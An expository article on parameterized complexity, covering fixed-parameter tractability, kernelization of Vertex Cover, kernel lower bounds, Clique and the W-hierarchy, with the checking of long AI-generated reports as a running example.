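# Parameterized complexity: when checking is cheap because some structural quantity is small

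## Measuring the cost of checking by more than input length

Parameterized complexity is a branch of computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Classical complexity theory expresses that time or memory as a function of the input length n, the size of the whole object to be searched or checked. This size might be measured in the digits of a number, the vertices of a graph or the lines of a program. Parameterized complexity adds a second number, the parameter k, which is given with each instance of a problem and is expected to stay small as n grows. It might be the size of a solution, the number of interacting parts in a system, or the length of a specification (a statement of the property that an object must have). Two problems that seem equally hard when measured by n alone can differ greatly in difficulty when k is also considered.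 Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed the theory in the early 1990s, with graphs and circuits in mind. A newer use is in thinking about AI systems, whose output can be far longer than a person would read.

### Polynomial time and certificates

On the standard view, a problem is feasible if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and write P for the class of yes-or-no problems that algorithms can solve within it. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed this view in separate papers in 1965. Edmonds had found an algorithm that pairs off as many vertices of a graph as possible along its edges in at most about n⁴ steps, whereas trying every combination of edges takes exponential time. He called such an algorithm "good" in *Paths, Trees, and Flowers*, and remarked that in practice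 the gap between algebraic and exponential growth often matters more than the gap between finite and infinite. Cobham relied more on the fact that P stays the same class whichever machine one starts from. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can generally simulate faster designs while at most squaring or cubing the running time, as Cook (2022) explains in *The P versus NP Problem*. Experience also supports the proposal, because natural problems in P tend to have small exponents or to acquire them. For linear programming, the task of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, the exponent fell from 4 to about 2.38 in four decades. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) reviews these arguments and finds that they make P a plausible account of feasibility but not a conclusive one.

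A problem belongs to the companion class NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has a certificate, which is a string, at most polynomially longer than the instance, that a polynomial-time procedure can check. For example, the divisor 83 certifies that 8,051 is not prime, and a single division is enough to check it. Similarly, a colouring of a graph's vertices certifies that three colours suffice, with no edge joining two vertices of the same colour. Finding such a colouring may be much harder than checking one, since a graph with n vertices has 3ⁿ candidates. Three-colouring is NP-complete, which means that it lies in NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Whether any such algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

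Polynomial running time is only an approximate standard for feasibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that an algorithm with running time 2¹⁰⁰⁰·n counts as feasible by this standard, although it would never finish. An algorithm with running time 2 to the power 0.000001n counts as infeasible, although it would be faster than n² on inputs of ordinary size. Edmonds himself warned against letting any "rigid criterion" hold back useful algorithms that fail to meet it. Cook defends a narrower thesis, that a *natural* problem has a feasible algorithm exactly when it has a polynomial-time one. He adds that a class of problems with a parameter, which is the subject of parameterized complexity, does not generally count as natural. His example is the set of graphs that can be drawn without crossings on a surface with k holes.

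### What a parameter adds

Downey argues in *A Basic Parameterized Complexity Primer* that in real life we always know something about a problem besides its size. A classical decision problem consists of an input and a question, and a parameterized problem adds a parameter, which is some aspect of the input. Formally, a parameterized problem is a set of pairs (x, k), where x is a string of length n and k is a number, and the task is to decide whether a given pair belongs to the set. The same question can give rise to several parameterized problems. For example, if the question is whether a graph has a certain kind of solution, k could be the size of the solution or some measure of the graph's shape, and the difficulty of the problem may depend on which is used.

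A parameterized problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm decides it in at most

f(k) · n^c

steps, where c is a constant and f is any computable function of k alone. The function f may grow exponentially or worse. What the definition forbids is that k should creep into the exponent of n.

XP is the larger class in which that does happen. A problem is in XP if an algorithm solves it in time n^g(k), for some computable function g, so that each fixed k gives a polynomial but the polynomial's degree can climb as k rises. Trying all sets of k vertices in a graph, at a cost of roughly n^k, is the typical XP algorithm. Every FPT problem is in XP, and the two classes are provably different. (Between them lies a ladder of classes, the W-hierarchy, which researchers use as evidence that particular problems in XP are not FPT.)

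Some problems are harder still, because they are NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) even at some fixed value of the parameter. Such problems are called para-NP-hard. One example is graph colouring, with the number of colours as k. For k = 2 the problem is easy, because colouring one vertex determines the colours of its neighbours, then those of their neighbours, until the colouring is complete or two adjacent vertices get the same colour. If the graph is in separate pieces, this is done for each piece. For k = 3 the problem is already NP-complete. An algorithm running in time n^g(k) would solve three-colouring in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

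The difference between the FPT and XP forms is easiest to see in numbers. Here is the count of steps for an input of length n = 10,000, with 2^k·n as the FPT cost and n^k as the XP cost:

| k | 2^k · n | n^k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 320,000 | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | about 10 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| 20 | about 10 billion | 10⁸⁰ |
| 40 | about 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶⁰ |

At a billion steps a second, the FPT algorithm with k = 10 finishes in a hundredth of a second. The other algorithm needs 10³¹ seconds, more than ten trillion times the age of the universe. Doubling the input doubles the first running time and multiplies the second by 1,024. Yet for any fixed k both are polynomial in n, so a classification that recognises only P and not-P doesn't distinguish them. The FPT algorithm also becomes slow as k grows, as the table's middle column shows. With k = 40 it needs about four months, and each further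 unit of k doubles that. "Tractable" here means tractable while k is small, and how small k must be depends on f.

For some f, the algorithm is practical only when k is very small. Marx notes in *What's next?* that in the early results behind the theory, the values of f(k) were "astronomical towers of exponentials", far too large for practical use. For most FPT problems, researchers have since found algorithms with a tolerable f, often c^k for a modest constant c. Downey replies that the same complaint applies to polynomial time, since the definition of P allows an exponent of thirty million. That seems right as far as it goes. Knowing that a problem is in FPT, or in P, gives us a reason to look at the actual function, but we still have to look at it to tell whether the algorithm is practical.

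The definition has an equivalent form, useful for checking, in which the bound is a function of k alone plus a power of n, rather than a product of the two. If f(k) is at most n, then f(k)·n^c is at most n^(c+1). If f(k) is larger than n, then f(k)·n^c is less than f(k)^(c+1), which depends only on k. Either way, f(k)·n^c is at most n^(c+1) + f(k)^(c+1). The first term grows polynomially with the length of the object, and the second does not depend on the length at all. The exponent on n rises from c to c+1.

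### How Downey and Fellows came to the theory

People had noticed the effect before anyone had a theory of it. Database researchers knew in the 1980s that evaluating queries, though hard in general, becomes easy when the query is fixed and only the data grows. Fellows had been working with Michael Langston on applications of a deep theorem by Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour. The theorem implies that, for any fixed graph H, an algorithm can test in time proportional to n³ whether a larger graph contains H as a minor, meaning that one can obtain H from the larger graph by deleting vertices and edges and contracting edges. The constant of proportionality is enormous and depends on H, so the running time already has the form f(k)·n^c. In 1989 Fellows, Abrahamson, Ellis and Mata published a first attempt at a general framework.

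Downey, in *The Birth and Early Years of Parameterized Complexity*, recalls meeting Fellows at a combinatorics conference in Palmerston North, New Zealand, in December 1990. Downey was a logician who had recently taught himself complexity theory, and Fellows gave him the 1989 paper and a problem to work on. Downey thought the paper had an exciting idea, but its definitions were too unwieldy to prove anything with. He proposed replacing them with the pairs (x, k). By 18 December Fellows had summarised the new definitions and his plan for the W-hierarchy in an e-mail. A draft followed in March 1991. FOCS, one of the field's two leading conferences, rejected it, and a stronger version appeared at a more specialised conference in 1992.

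Practical use was not the motive at first. "As for practical, I don't know," Fellows wrote in February 1991. Downey dates the change of mind to 1992, when he and Fellows began to see FPT algorithms as a systematic way of coping with NP-hard problems and moved away from the Robertson–Seymour material. They kept polynomial time as the underlying idea of feasibility but wanted to refine it by allowing some exponential running time where the structure of real inputs keeps it under control.

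### Why checking may need a parameter

The discussion so far has been about solving problems. Checking a certificate for an NP problem takes polynomial time without the help of any parameter. If an AI system reports that three colours suffice for a graph, for example, it can print the colouring, and the check is one pass over the edges. But much of what people want to check does not come with such a certificate.

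There may be no certificate to check. Cook observes that if P equalled NP in a practical way, computers could find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, because machines can easily recognise correct formal proofs. He extends the idea to designing aeroplane wings, devising physical theories and composing music, but says this depends on how far someone can find an efficient algorithm for *recognising* a good result, which he calls a fundamental problem in artificial intelligence. A research plan or a legal brief has no agreed procedure that takes the text plus a short string and returns "good" or "bad", and the definition of NP requires such a procedure.

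Some properties must hold for every input. A program that takes 64 bits of input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. One bad input certifies that the program is faulty, but there is no equally obvious certificate that it has none. Similarly, a delivery route of 300 kilometres proves that a route of that length exists, but not that no shorter one does. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP. The standard example is deciding whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. Cook notes that the conjecture NP ≠ coNP is equivalent to the claim that no formal proof system has short proofs for all formulas that are true under every assignment. Short proofs may still exist in particular cases. For example, a number's complete prime factorisation can certify that it has no divisor between 2 and some bound. But one should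 not expect a method that supplies a short proof every time. Without a short proof, a checker must examine the object itself, and how long that takes may depend heavily on whether some structural quantity in the object is small.

The remaining difficulty is that some steps take longer than others. Ladha and colleagues mention that specialists in property testing, which studies how much one can learn about an object from a few samples, treat even reading the whole input as infeasible. It is often infeasible for people who review AI output, too. A reviewer who needs five seconds per line would take about 35 working weeks to check a million-line program, even though the check takes linear time, which is about the best that classical theory could offer. An FPT bound doesn't help either if the reviewer has to do all f(k)·n^c steps. It does help if the work divides as in the sum above, with a machine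 doing whatever grows with n and the person doing only what grows with k. The definition of FPT doesn't guarantee this division, because it counts steps without regard to who performs them.

### The question about AI output

So there are two ways to model a verifier, the limited party that checks a claim. On one model the verifier can cope with any check that takes polynomial time in the length of the output. On the other the verifier can cope with very long outputs provided that some other quantity stays small, and is lost when it does not. The models lead to different advice. If the first is right, the remedy for a difficult check is a shorter output or a faster computer. If the second is right, output can be as long as one likes, within reason, and the effort should go into keeping k down. Is checking AI output better modelled as easy for small parameters than as polynomial-time? There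 is unlikely to be one answer for proofs, programs, neural networks and arguments alike, and in each case it turns on four things:

- **What is long?** This fixes n. It may be the output itself, or something behind it, such as the network that produced it.
- **What is the parameter?** Anyone can attach any number to an instance, so the choice has content only if there is some reason to expect that number to stay small.
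- **What form does the cost take?** It may be f(k)·n^c, or n^k, or exponential at a fixed k as with colouring, and the unit may be a machine step or a human judgement.
- **Who controls the parameter?** It could be the checker, the producer of the output, or neither.

The last of these hardly arises in the classical theory, which takes instances as given. It matters when one party produces an object and another has to check it. Downey has an example that fits, although he uses it for a different purpose. Regular languages are among the simplest kinds of pattern. If one is given as a regular expression, a compact formula for the pattern, a computer can decide in linear time whether a string belongs to it. If it is given as the output of an arbitrary Turing machine, the question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it in every case. The language is the same in both cases, but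 the form the producer chooses makes the check easy or impossible. Unless the checker can insist on a regular expression, the parameter stays small only as long as the producer keeps it small.

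## Vertex Cover: fast search and shrinking an instance to a small core

Suppose an AI system writes a report containing 5,000 statements, and some pairs of them contradict each other. Would deleting ten statements remove every contradiction? If we draw a vertex for each statement and an edge for each contradiction, this becomes Vertex Cover, one of the most studied problems in parameterized complexity. Given a graph and a number k, the task is to decide whether some set of at most k vertices, called a cover, contains at least one end of every edge. Downey motivates the problem similarly, with a graph of conflicts among perhaps 10¹² biological data points, about fifty of which cause the conflicts.

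Vertex Cover is NP-complete. The ten statements would prove that the answer is yes, but finding them, or showing that no such ten exist, is harder. There are about 2.7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose ten statements from 5,000, and trying them all takes time that grows roughly as n^k.

### Branching on a contradiction

If statements u and v contradict each other, at least one of them must be deleted. The search tries both options: it deletes u and checks whether nine more deletions are enough, then restores u, deletes v and checks again. Each check repeats this step on another contradiction. A branch succeeds if no contradiction remains, and fails if one still remains after ten deletions. Marx (2017), in *Parameterized Algorithms and Complexity*, draws the choices as a tree of height at most k, which has at most 2^k leaves, or 1,024 when k is ten. If every branch fails, the answer is no, because a set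 of ten deletions that worked would include at least one statement from each contradiction, and choosing those statements would lead to a branch that succeeds. The length of the report affects only the time it takes to find the next contradiction, so the total is about 2^k · n steps.

The tree is smaller if we branch on a statement v that contradicts at least three others. We either delete v, which uses one deletion, or keep v and delete every statement it contradicts, which uses at least three. Let T(k) be the largest possible number of leaves. Then T(k) = T(k−1) + T(k−3), which grows like 1.466^k and gives 28 leaves for k = 10. Once no statement contradicts more than two others, the graph consists of separate paths and cycles, and the best deletions are easy to work out.

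Researchers have spent decades improving the branching rules. The record stood at 1.2738^k for more than ten years, until Harris and Narayanaswamy (2022), in *A faster algorithm for Vertex Cover parameterized by solution size*, reached 1.25284^k. Clinch, Gaspers and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Randomized Algorithm for Vertex Cover*, then used a program to generate the branching rules and reached 1.25281^k with a randomized algorithm. They explain the benefit of randomness with four statements that all contradict one another. At least three must be deleted, so deleting one at random is right with probability at least 3/4. Repeating the algorithm to make up for wrong guesses multiplies the running time by only 4/3 per deletion, compared with 1.466 for the two-way branching above.

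The change in the fifth decimal place is of no practical interest, but the distance from 2 to 1.25 is. For k = 100, 2^k is about 10³⁰ and 1.25284^k is about six billion. (For large enough k even this base is beatable, since the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 imply subexponential ones for Vertex Cover, as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out.)

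### Shrinking the report first

Another approach is to discard most of the report before searching. Sam Buss noticed that any statement that contradicts more than k others must be deleted, because keeping it would require deleting all of those others, which is more than the k deletions allowed. With k = 10, a computer can delete any statement that contradicts eleven or more others, reduce k by one, and repeat with the new k until the rule no longer applies.

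After that, each remaining statement is in at most k contradictions, so deleting k statements removes at most k² contradictions. With k = 10, the answer is no if more than 100 contradictions are left. Otherwise, we can drop the statements that contradict nothing. Any cover has at most ten statements, and every other remaining statement must contradict at least one of them. Each statement in the cover contradicts at most ten others, so at most k² + k = 110 statements remain, however many the report had originally.

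The result is a kernel, an equivalent instance computed in polynomial time whose size has a bound that depends only on k. A kernel gives the additive form of the FPT bound. Algorithm designers usually shrink the instance again at each node of the search tree. Downey's example is 3-Hitting Set, a related problem with triples instead of pairs. Interleaving shrinking and searching reduces the search time for this problem from 2.27^k · k³ to 2.27^k.

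A linear program leaves even fewer statements. It gives each statement a value between 0 and 1 so that the two values at every contradiction add up to at least 1, and it makes the total as small as possible. A cover is a solution that uses only 0 and 1, so no cover can be smaller than the minimum total, λ. If λ is more than k, the answer is no. Otherwise, as Harris and Narayanaswamy recall, a network-flow computation quickly finds an optimal solution in which every value is 0, ½ or 1. George Nemhauser and Leslie Trotter showed in the 1970s that some smallest cover contains all the statements with value 1 and none with value 0.

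Their result has a short proof, which starts with a smallest cover, removes its statements with value 0, and adds any statements with value 1 that it lacks. The new set is still a cover, because a statement with value 0 can contradict only statements with value 1. If the new cover were larger, more statements would have been added than removed. Slightly lowering the values of the added statements, and raising those of the removed ones by the same amount, would then satisfy every constraint with a smaller total. But the total was already as small as possible, so the new cover is no larger than the original.

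So the computer can delete the statements with value 1 and set aside those with value 0. Each remaining statement contributes ½ to a total of at most k, so at most 2k remain. For the report, that is at most 20 statements, with at most 100 contradictions among them if Buss's rule has run first. There isn't much room for improvement, because a kernel with 1.36k vertices would imply P = NP, as Bodlaender, Downey and colleagues (2007) note in *On Problems without Polynomial Kernels*.

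All this depends on k being small, which is largely up to the writer of the report. *Faster Parameterized Algorithms using Linear Programming* (2012) points out that k must be at least the largest number of edges that share no vertex. For example, if eleven contradictions involve 22 different statements, ten deletions can't resolve them all. A checker can look for such contradictions greedily, by picking one, setting both its statements aside and repeating. If this stops after m contradictions, deleting all 2m statements would resolve every contradiction. For k = 10, the answer is therefore yes if m is at most 5 and no if m is at least 11, and a search is needed only if m is from 6 to 10.

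Each separate contradictory pair that a writer adds raises the necessary k by one. This need not make the problem hard, because a better parameter for such a report is μ = k − λ, the excess of k over the linear program's lower bound λ. Harris and Narayanaswamy cite an algorithm whose running time is 2.3146^μ times a polynomial. A report with 300 separate contradictory pairs and no other contradictions needs 300 deletions, but its μ is zero when k = 300.

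### Every FPT problem has a kernel

Buss's rule might seem to be a lucky feature of Vertex Cover. In fact a decidable problem is FPT exactly when it has a kernel. One direction is straightforward. If a problem has a kernel, compute it and then run any algorithm that decides the problem. The kernel's size has a bound that depends only on k, and so does the time this last step takes. (The word "decidable" is necessary. If k is simply the length of the input, every instance is its own kernel, even for a problem that no algorithm can solve.)

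For the other direction, suppose an algorithm solves the problem in at most f(k) · n^c steps. The procedure runs it for n^(c+1) steps. If the algorithm finishes, the procedure replaces the instance with a tiny one that has the same answer. If it does not finish, then f(k) · n^c is greater than n^(c+1), so n is less than f(k). The instance is then already small enough to meet the definition, and the procedure returns it unchanged.

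This kernel is useless as preprocessing because the procedure either solves the whole problem or returns the instance unchanged. The bound on its size is also as large as f(k), which is 2^k for the simple search tree. For k = 20 that is about a million, so the procedure would return the 5,000-statement report unchanged. Buss's rule gives a kernel with at most 400 contradictions. In practice, it therefore matters most whether a problem has a *polynomial* kernel, one whose size is at most a fixed power of k.

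### Why some problems have no polynomial kernel

The k-Path problem asks whether a graph contains a path through k different vertices. It is FPT by a method called colour-coding, which colours the vertices at random with k colours and looks for a path with one vertex of each colour. The search takes about 2^k steps per edge. A given k-vertex path receives k different colours with probability at least e^(−k), so repeating this around e^k times will probably find a path if one exists. Nobody has found a polynomial kernel for k-Path, and Bodlaender and colleagues explained why.

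Suppose k-Path did have a polynomial kernel, and we want to know whether any of t graphs, each with n vertices, has a path through k vertices. Placed side by side, the graphs form one big graph, which has such a path exactly when at least one of them does. The parameter is still k, so the kernel would shrink the big graph to a size polynomial in k, and therefore in n, however large t is. With a million graphs and a kernel of a thousand bits, the procedure would have to discard nearly all the graphs in polynomial time, without ever losing the only one with such a path.

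Bodlaender and colleagues call such a procedure a distillation algorithm, and it is now usually known as OR-distillation. For a problem L, it takes instances x₁, …, x_t and runs in time polynomial in their total length. It outputs one instance y that is a yes-instance exactly when at least one of the x's is. And the length of y is at most polynomial in the length of the longest x, regardless of t. (If the graphs come with different values of k, they go into separate piles, at most n of them. The kernels of the piles then translate into a single instance, because k-Path is NP-complete.)

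Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam showed that no NP-complete problem is likely to have an OR-distillation. Their argument is a counting one:

1. Consider all the no-instances of length up to n, and say there are N of them. The distillation turns any list of t no-instances into another no-instance of at most b bits, where b depends on n but not on t. Choose t = b + 1.
2. There are N^t such lists and fewer than 2^t possible outputs. Some output y must therefore come from more than (N/2)^t lists.
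3. Let G be the number of different no-instances that occur in those lists. From G instances one can form only G^t lists, so G is more than N/2. This one string y accounts for over half of all the no-instances.
4. Put y on a reference list and repeat with the no-instances that are left. After at most n + 1 rounds, none are.

Anyone with the reference list can check a proof that x is a no-instance. The proof consists of t − 1 other instances that the distillation combines with x into a string on the list. A yes-instance has no such proof, because the distillation turns any group containing one into a yes-instance, and the list contains only no-instances.

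So "no" answers to an NP-complete problem would have short certificates, checkable in polynomial time with the help of a text that depends only on the input length. Complexity theorists write this as coNP ⊆ NP/poly, or equivalently NP ⊆ coNP/poly. It is slightly weaker than NP = coNP and nearly as hard to believe, since it would make the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of classes built on NP, collapse to its third level. Unless the hierarchy collapses, k-Path has no polynomial kernel. *Infeasibility of instance compression and succinct PCPs for NP*, by Fortnow and Santhanam, extends the result to outputs that are instances of a different problem, so a cleverer encoding would not help either.

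The argument does not touch Vertex Cover, because placing graphs side by side adds up the covers they need, and k grows with t.

For other problems, placing graphs side by side gives an AND instead of an OR. For example, a collection of separate graphs has treewidth (a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree) at most k exactly when every one of them does. Bodlaender and colleagues suspected that distillation was impossible here too, but could not connect it to any standard conjecture. Their counting argument relies on a single yes-instance making the output a yes-instance, which doesn't happen with an AND. Andrew Drucker made that connection in 2012 with a different argument. An output much shorter than the list of inputs can carry little information about any one of them, so swapping one typical yes-instance for another barely changes the distribution of outputs. Swapping in a no-instance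 must change it completely, because the answer changes. This difference is enough to recognise no-instances, which again leads to NP ⊆ coNP/poly.

### Consulting an all-powerful party

Vertex Cover has a polynomial kernel, but how small can it be? The linear program leaves only 2k vertices, but there may be nearly 2k² edges among them. Dell and van Melkebeek (2010), in *Satisfiability Allows No Nontrivial Sparsification Unless The Polynomial-Time Hierarchy Collapses*, showed that this is close to unavoidable. Their proof uses a game between two parties, a clerk who holds the entire input but can do only polynomial-time work, and an oracle who can compute anything but sees none of the input. They cooperate to find the answer, and only the bits that the clerk sends count.

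Any kernel gives a protocol: the clerk shrinks the instance and sends the kernel, and the oracle replies yes or no. For the 5,000-statement report, the clerk can number the 20 remaining statements and send one bit for each of the 190 pairs, together with the remaining budget. Dell and van Melkebeek proved that, unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly, no protocol for Vertex Cover lets the clerk send only on the order of k^(2−ε) bits, for any ε above zero. This limit applies to the total the clerk sends, so spreading the bits over many messages doesn't help. Buss's bound of k² edges is therefore essentially the best possible.

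The proof packs many problems into one graph using cliques, sets of vertices that are all joined to one another. A set of vertices is a clique exactly when the other vertices cover all the *missing* edges, so results about cliques carry over to covers. A standard construction turns a logical formula with s clauses into a graph that has a clique of s vertices exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Dell and van Melkebeek overlap t such graphs on a grid with s columns and, for large t, little more than √t rows, whereas placing them side by side would take about s·t vertices. Each formula gets its own straight line, and two lines meet in at most one point, so no two formulas share an edge. They choose the slopes from a set of numbers in which no three are evenly spaced, to prevent cliques that mix pieces of several lines.

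The packed graph has roughly s·√t vertices. If a protocol used only n^(2−ε) bits on n vertices, it would handle all t formulas with about (s·√t)^(2−ε) bits, which is less than one bit per formula once t is large enough. Fortnow and Santhanam's counting argument then applies again, this time counting whole conversations instead of outputs. The oracle's replies depend only on what the clerk has sent, so c bits allow fewer than 2^(c+1) conversations.

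The lower bounds still apply if a human expert replaces the oracle and a machine extracts "just the hard part" of a task, since no human is more capable than the oracle. Polynomial-time preprocessing cannot in general reduce what the expert must read to much below k² bits for Vertex Cover, or to any polynomial in k for k-Path. Splitting the hard part into small questions sometimes helps, but the number of questions may then grow with the input. Dell and van Melkebeek discuss a problem that has no polynomial kernel but that a machine can solve by asking at most n questions of size about k³ each. Under the assumption behind the lower bounds, n^(1−ε) questions of polynomial size are not enough. Many experts could share the n questions, but one expert would be no better off than with a long document.

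Suppose a more powerful system, a prover, gives the clerk hints. If the answer to Vertex Cover is "yes", the hint can be the cover itself, and the clerk need not consult anyone. For a "no", Dell and van Melkebeek allow the clerk to use any hints, provided that none could make it reject a true yes-instance, and the bound of about k² still holds.

These bounds concern the worst case as k grows, so they have little bearing on k = 10. They also apply to a clerk limited to polynomial-time work, whereas a real computer would search the 1,024 leaves without calling the expert. In the invented report, human judgement is needed earlier, to decide which statements contradict each other. Its 5,000 statements form about 12.5 million pairs, and no kernel reduces that number, because Buss's rule starts from a finished list of contradictions. The combinatorial core that remains after shrinking is hard in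 the sense of complexity theory, and it is also the part people are least suited to do.

A kernel isn't always something a person can read, either. Buss's rule and the linear program only remove statements, so they leave a piece of the original report. Someone who doesn't trust the machine can even check each use of Buss's rule by reading at most eleven contradictions. Other rules build new objects. One that Harris and Narayanaswamy use deletes a vertex with exactly two neighbours and merges those neighbours into a new vertex. This preserves the answer, but the new vertex doesn't stand for any statement that somebody made.

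### Kernels in practice

Reduction rules often do much better than their guarantees. Bodlaender and colleagues mention Karsten Weihe's work in the late 1990s on choosing stations so that every train in Europe passes a maintenance point. A simple rule was enough to solve that problem efficiently. According to Downey, implementations of Vertex Cover algorithms handled k of about 400 in the early 2000s. About a decade later, Michael Langston's team was routinely solving biological instances with millions of vertices and covers of thousands of vertices. The PACE challenge, an annual competition for solvers of such problems, chose Vertex Cover in 2019, and the winning program applied reduction rules before combining local search with branching.

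An algorithm's klam value, which Downey and Fellows introduced in their 1999 textbook, is a rough guide to how large a k it can handle. For a running time of f(k) + n^c, with c at most 3, the klam value is the largest k for which f(k) stays below 10²⁰, taken as a limit on the steps of any realistic computation. Ignoring constant factors, 2^k has a klam value of 66, 1.2738^k has 190, and 1.25284^k has 204. Langston's team found covers in the thousands, far above these values. The klam value reflects the worst instance for each k, whereas reduction rules can evidently remove a good deal of the biological data.

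The limit of 10²⁰ suits machines, but the same calculation works for a human reader. If a person can examine 1,000 items, they can read a kernel with k² items up to k = 31, but one with 2^k items only up to k = 9.

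## Clique: a small parameter that does not make the problem easy

Suppose now that the 5,000 items are sources, some pairs of which corroborate each other, and we want to know whether there are ten that all corroborate one another. If we draw a vertex for each source and an edge for each corroborating pair, this is the Clique problem of deciding whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another. As before, n = 5,000 and k = 10, and Clique is NP-complete, like Vertex Cover. But nobody has found an FPT algorithm for Clique, and complexity theorists generally believe none exists.

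The search tree for Vertex Cover stays small because each contradiction forces a deletion and only ten deletions are allowed. In Clique, if two sources do *not* corroborate each other, we have to leave one of them out. But we leave out 4,990 sources in total, so a tree built on these choices could be 4,990 levels deep.

Buss's rule fails too. It relies on the fact that a statement with more than ten contradictions must be removed, but a source that corroborates thousands of others need not belong to any set of ten that all corroborate one another. We can discard a source that corroborates fewer than nine others, but there may be no such source. For example, suppose the sources form nine nearly equal groups, and two sources corroborate each other exactly when they are in different groups. Each source then corroborates more than 4,400 others, but any ten sources include two from the same group,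 so no ten all corroborate one another.

### Trying every group

Testing all 2.7 × 10³⁰ groups of ten at a billion a second would take about 85 trillion years. Lance Fortnow gives a similar example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, and he says nobody knows an algorithm significantly faster than trying all the groups.

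Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak published a modest speed-up in 1985. To look for nine sources that all corroborate one another, their method lists every triple of sources that do so and treats each triple as a vertex of a new graph. It joins two triples if all six sources corroborate one another, so the nine sources correspond to a triangle in the new graph. To find a triangle among N vertices, the method writes the graph as an N × N table of zeros and ones and multiplies the table by itself as a matrix. Each entry of the product counts the vertices joined to both the row's vertex and the column's, so a triangle exists if some entry is positive where those two vertices are themselves joined.

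Known methods can multiply such tables in about N^2.37 steps, which brings the cost of Clique down from n^k to roughly n^(0.79k). No method can take fewer than N² steps, because the product has N² entries, so this approach will never get below n^(2k/3). For ten sources, we could run the search for nine among the corroborators of each source in turn. That takes around 10²⁸ steps, ignoring constant factors, and a table with up to 4 × 10²⁰ entries. (A well-known proof that the exponent must grow in proportion to k assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and so lost its basis in October 2026, although the bound itself may still be true, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).)

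Clique becomes easy if the parameter is d, the largest number of corroborations that any source has, instead of the size of the group. If no source corroborates more than 20 others, a computer can take each source in turn and try every choice of nine from its corroborators. That is 167,960 choices per source and about 840 million in all, which takes about a second. In general the running time is about 2^d · n, so Clique is FPT with d as the parameter.

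### Translating one problem into another

Since nobody can prove outright that Clique is not FPT, the theory compares problems with one another. A parameterized reduction from problem A to problem B is an algorithm that turns each instance (x, k) of A into an instance (x′, k′) of B, under three conditions:

- The two instances have the same answer.
- The translation takes at most g(k) · n^c steps, for some computable function g and constant c.
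- The new parameter k′ is at most h(k), for some computable function h.

If B is FPT, then A is too, because we can translate an instance of A into one of B and run the algorithm for B. The last condition matters because that algorithm may take time exponential in k′. If k′ could grow with n, the total running time could be exponential in n.

Clique reduces in this way to Multicolored Clique, in which every vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each. For instance, we might want ten sources from ten different countries. The reduction makes k copies of every vertex, one in each colour, and joins two copies if they have different colours and their original vertices were joined. If v₁, …, v_k form a clique in the original graph, then the copies of each vᵢ in colour i form a multicoloured clique. Conversely, the original vertices of a multicoloured clique were all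 joined to one another, and they are all different because no vertex is joined to itself. Our 5,000 sources become 50,000 coloured ones, and k is still ten. *A Survey on Parameterized Inapproximability* (2021) points out that the reverse reduction is even simpler, since we only have to remove the edges between vertices of the same colour and ignore the colours.

Most of the standard reductions between NP-complete problems fail the last condition. One example is the reduction from Independent Set, the problem of finding k vertices with no edges among them, to Vertex Cover. A set of vertices is independent exactly when all the other vertices form a cover, so a graph with n vertices has an independent set of size k exactly when it has a cover of size n − k. This is enough to prove that Vertex Cover is NP-hard, but in a 5,000-vertex graph it turns a search for ten independent vertices into a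 search for a cover of 4,990, and even the 1.25284^k algorithm would then need about 10⁴⁸⁸ steps. The usual reduction from Clique to Independent Set qualifies because it swaps edges with non-edges and leaves k unchanged. Downey remarks that such reductions are uncommon.

### The W-hierarchy

Downey and Fellows used circuits to classify the problems that seem not to be FPT. A Boolean circuit takes inputs that are on or off and combines them through AND, OR and NOT gates into a single output. The basic question is whether the output can be on when exactly k inputs are on. A gate is big if it has more than two inputs. The weft of a circuit is the largest number of big gates on any path from an input to the output, and its depth is the largest number of gates of any size on such a path. The class W[t] contains every problem that has a parameterized reduction to this question for circuits of weft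 t whose depth stays below some constant.

The circuit for Clique has one input for each source. For each pair of sources that do not corroborate each other, a few small gates output false if both inputs are on. One large AND gate combines the results, so the weft is 1 and Clique is in W[1]. Clique is also W[1]-complete, meaning that every problem in W[1] reduces to it.

Dominating Set asks for k vertices such that every other vertex is joined to at least one of them. In our example, these would be ten sources that together corroborate all the others. The circuit needs a big OR gate for each source, to test whether that source or one of its corroborators is on, and a big AND gate over all the ORs. The weft is 2, and Dominating Set is complete for W[2]. Splitting each big OR into small gates would make the circuit deeper as n grows. Classical reductions instead shorten long conditions by adding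 auxiliary variables, but some of these must also be on, and their number may be unrelated to k. Downey and Fellows came to believe early on that no parameterized reduction avoids this problem.

W[P] is the class with no limit on weft or depth. Altogether,

FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP.

We know that FPT and XP differ, so at least one of these inclusions is strict, but nobody has proved which.

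The levels also differ in how much work it takes to check a proposed solution. If someone names ten sources that supposedly corroborate one another, a checker has to compare 45 pairs, however many other sources exist. If the ten are instead claimed to corroborate all the other sources, the checker has to look at those 4,990 as well.

### Short computations and short proofs

A nondeterministic Turing machine may have several permitted moves at each step, and it accepts if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. The problem is to decide, given such a machine and a number k, whether the machine accepts within k steps. The long part of the input is the machine's description. A description of length n can allow around n moves at each step, so there are around n^k sequences to try.

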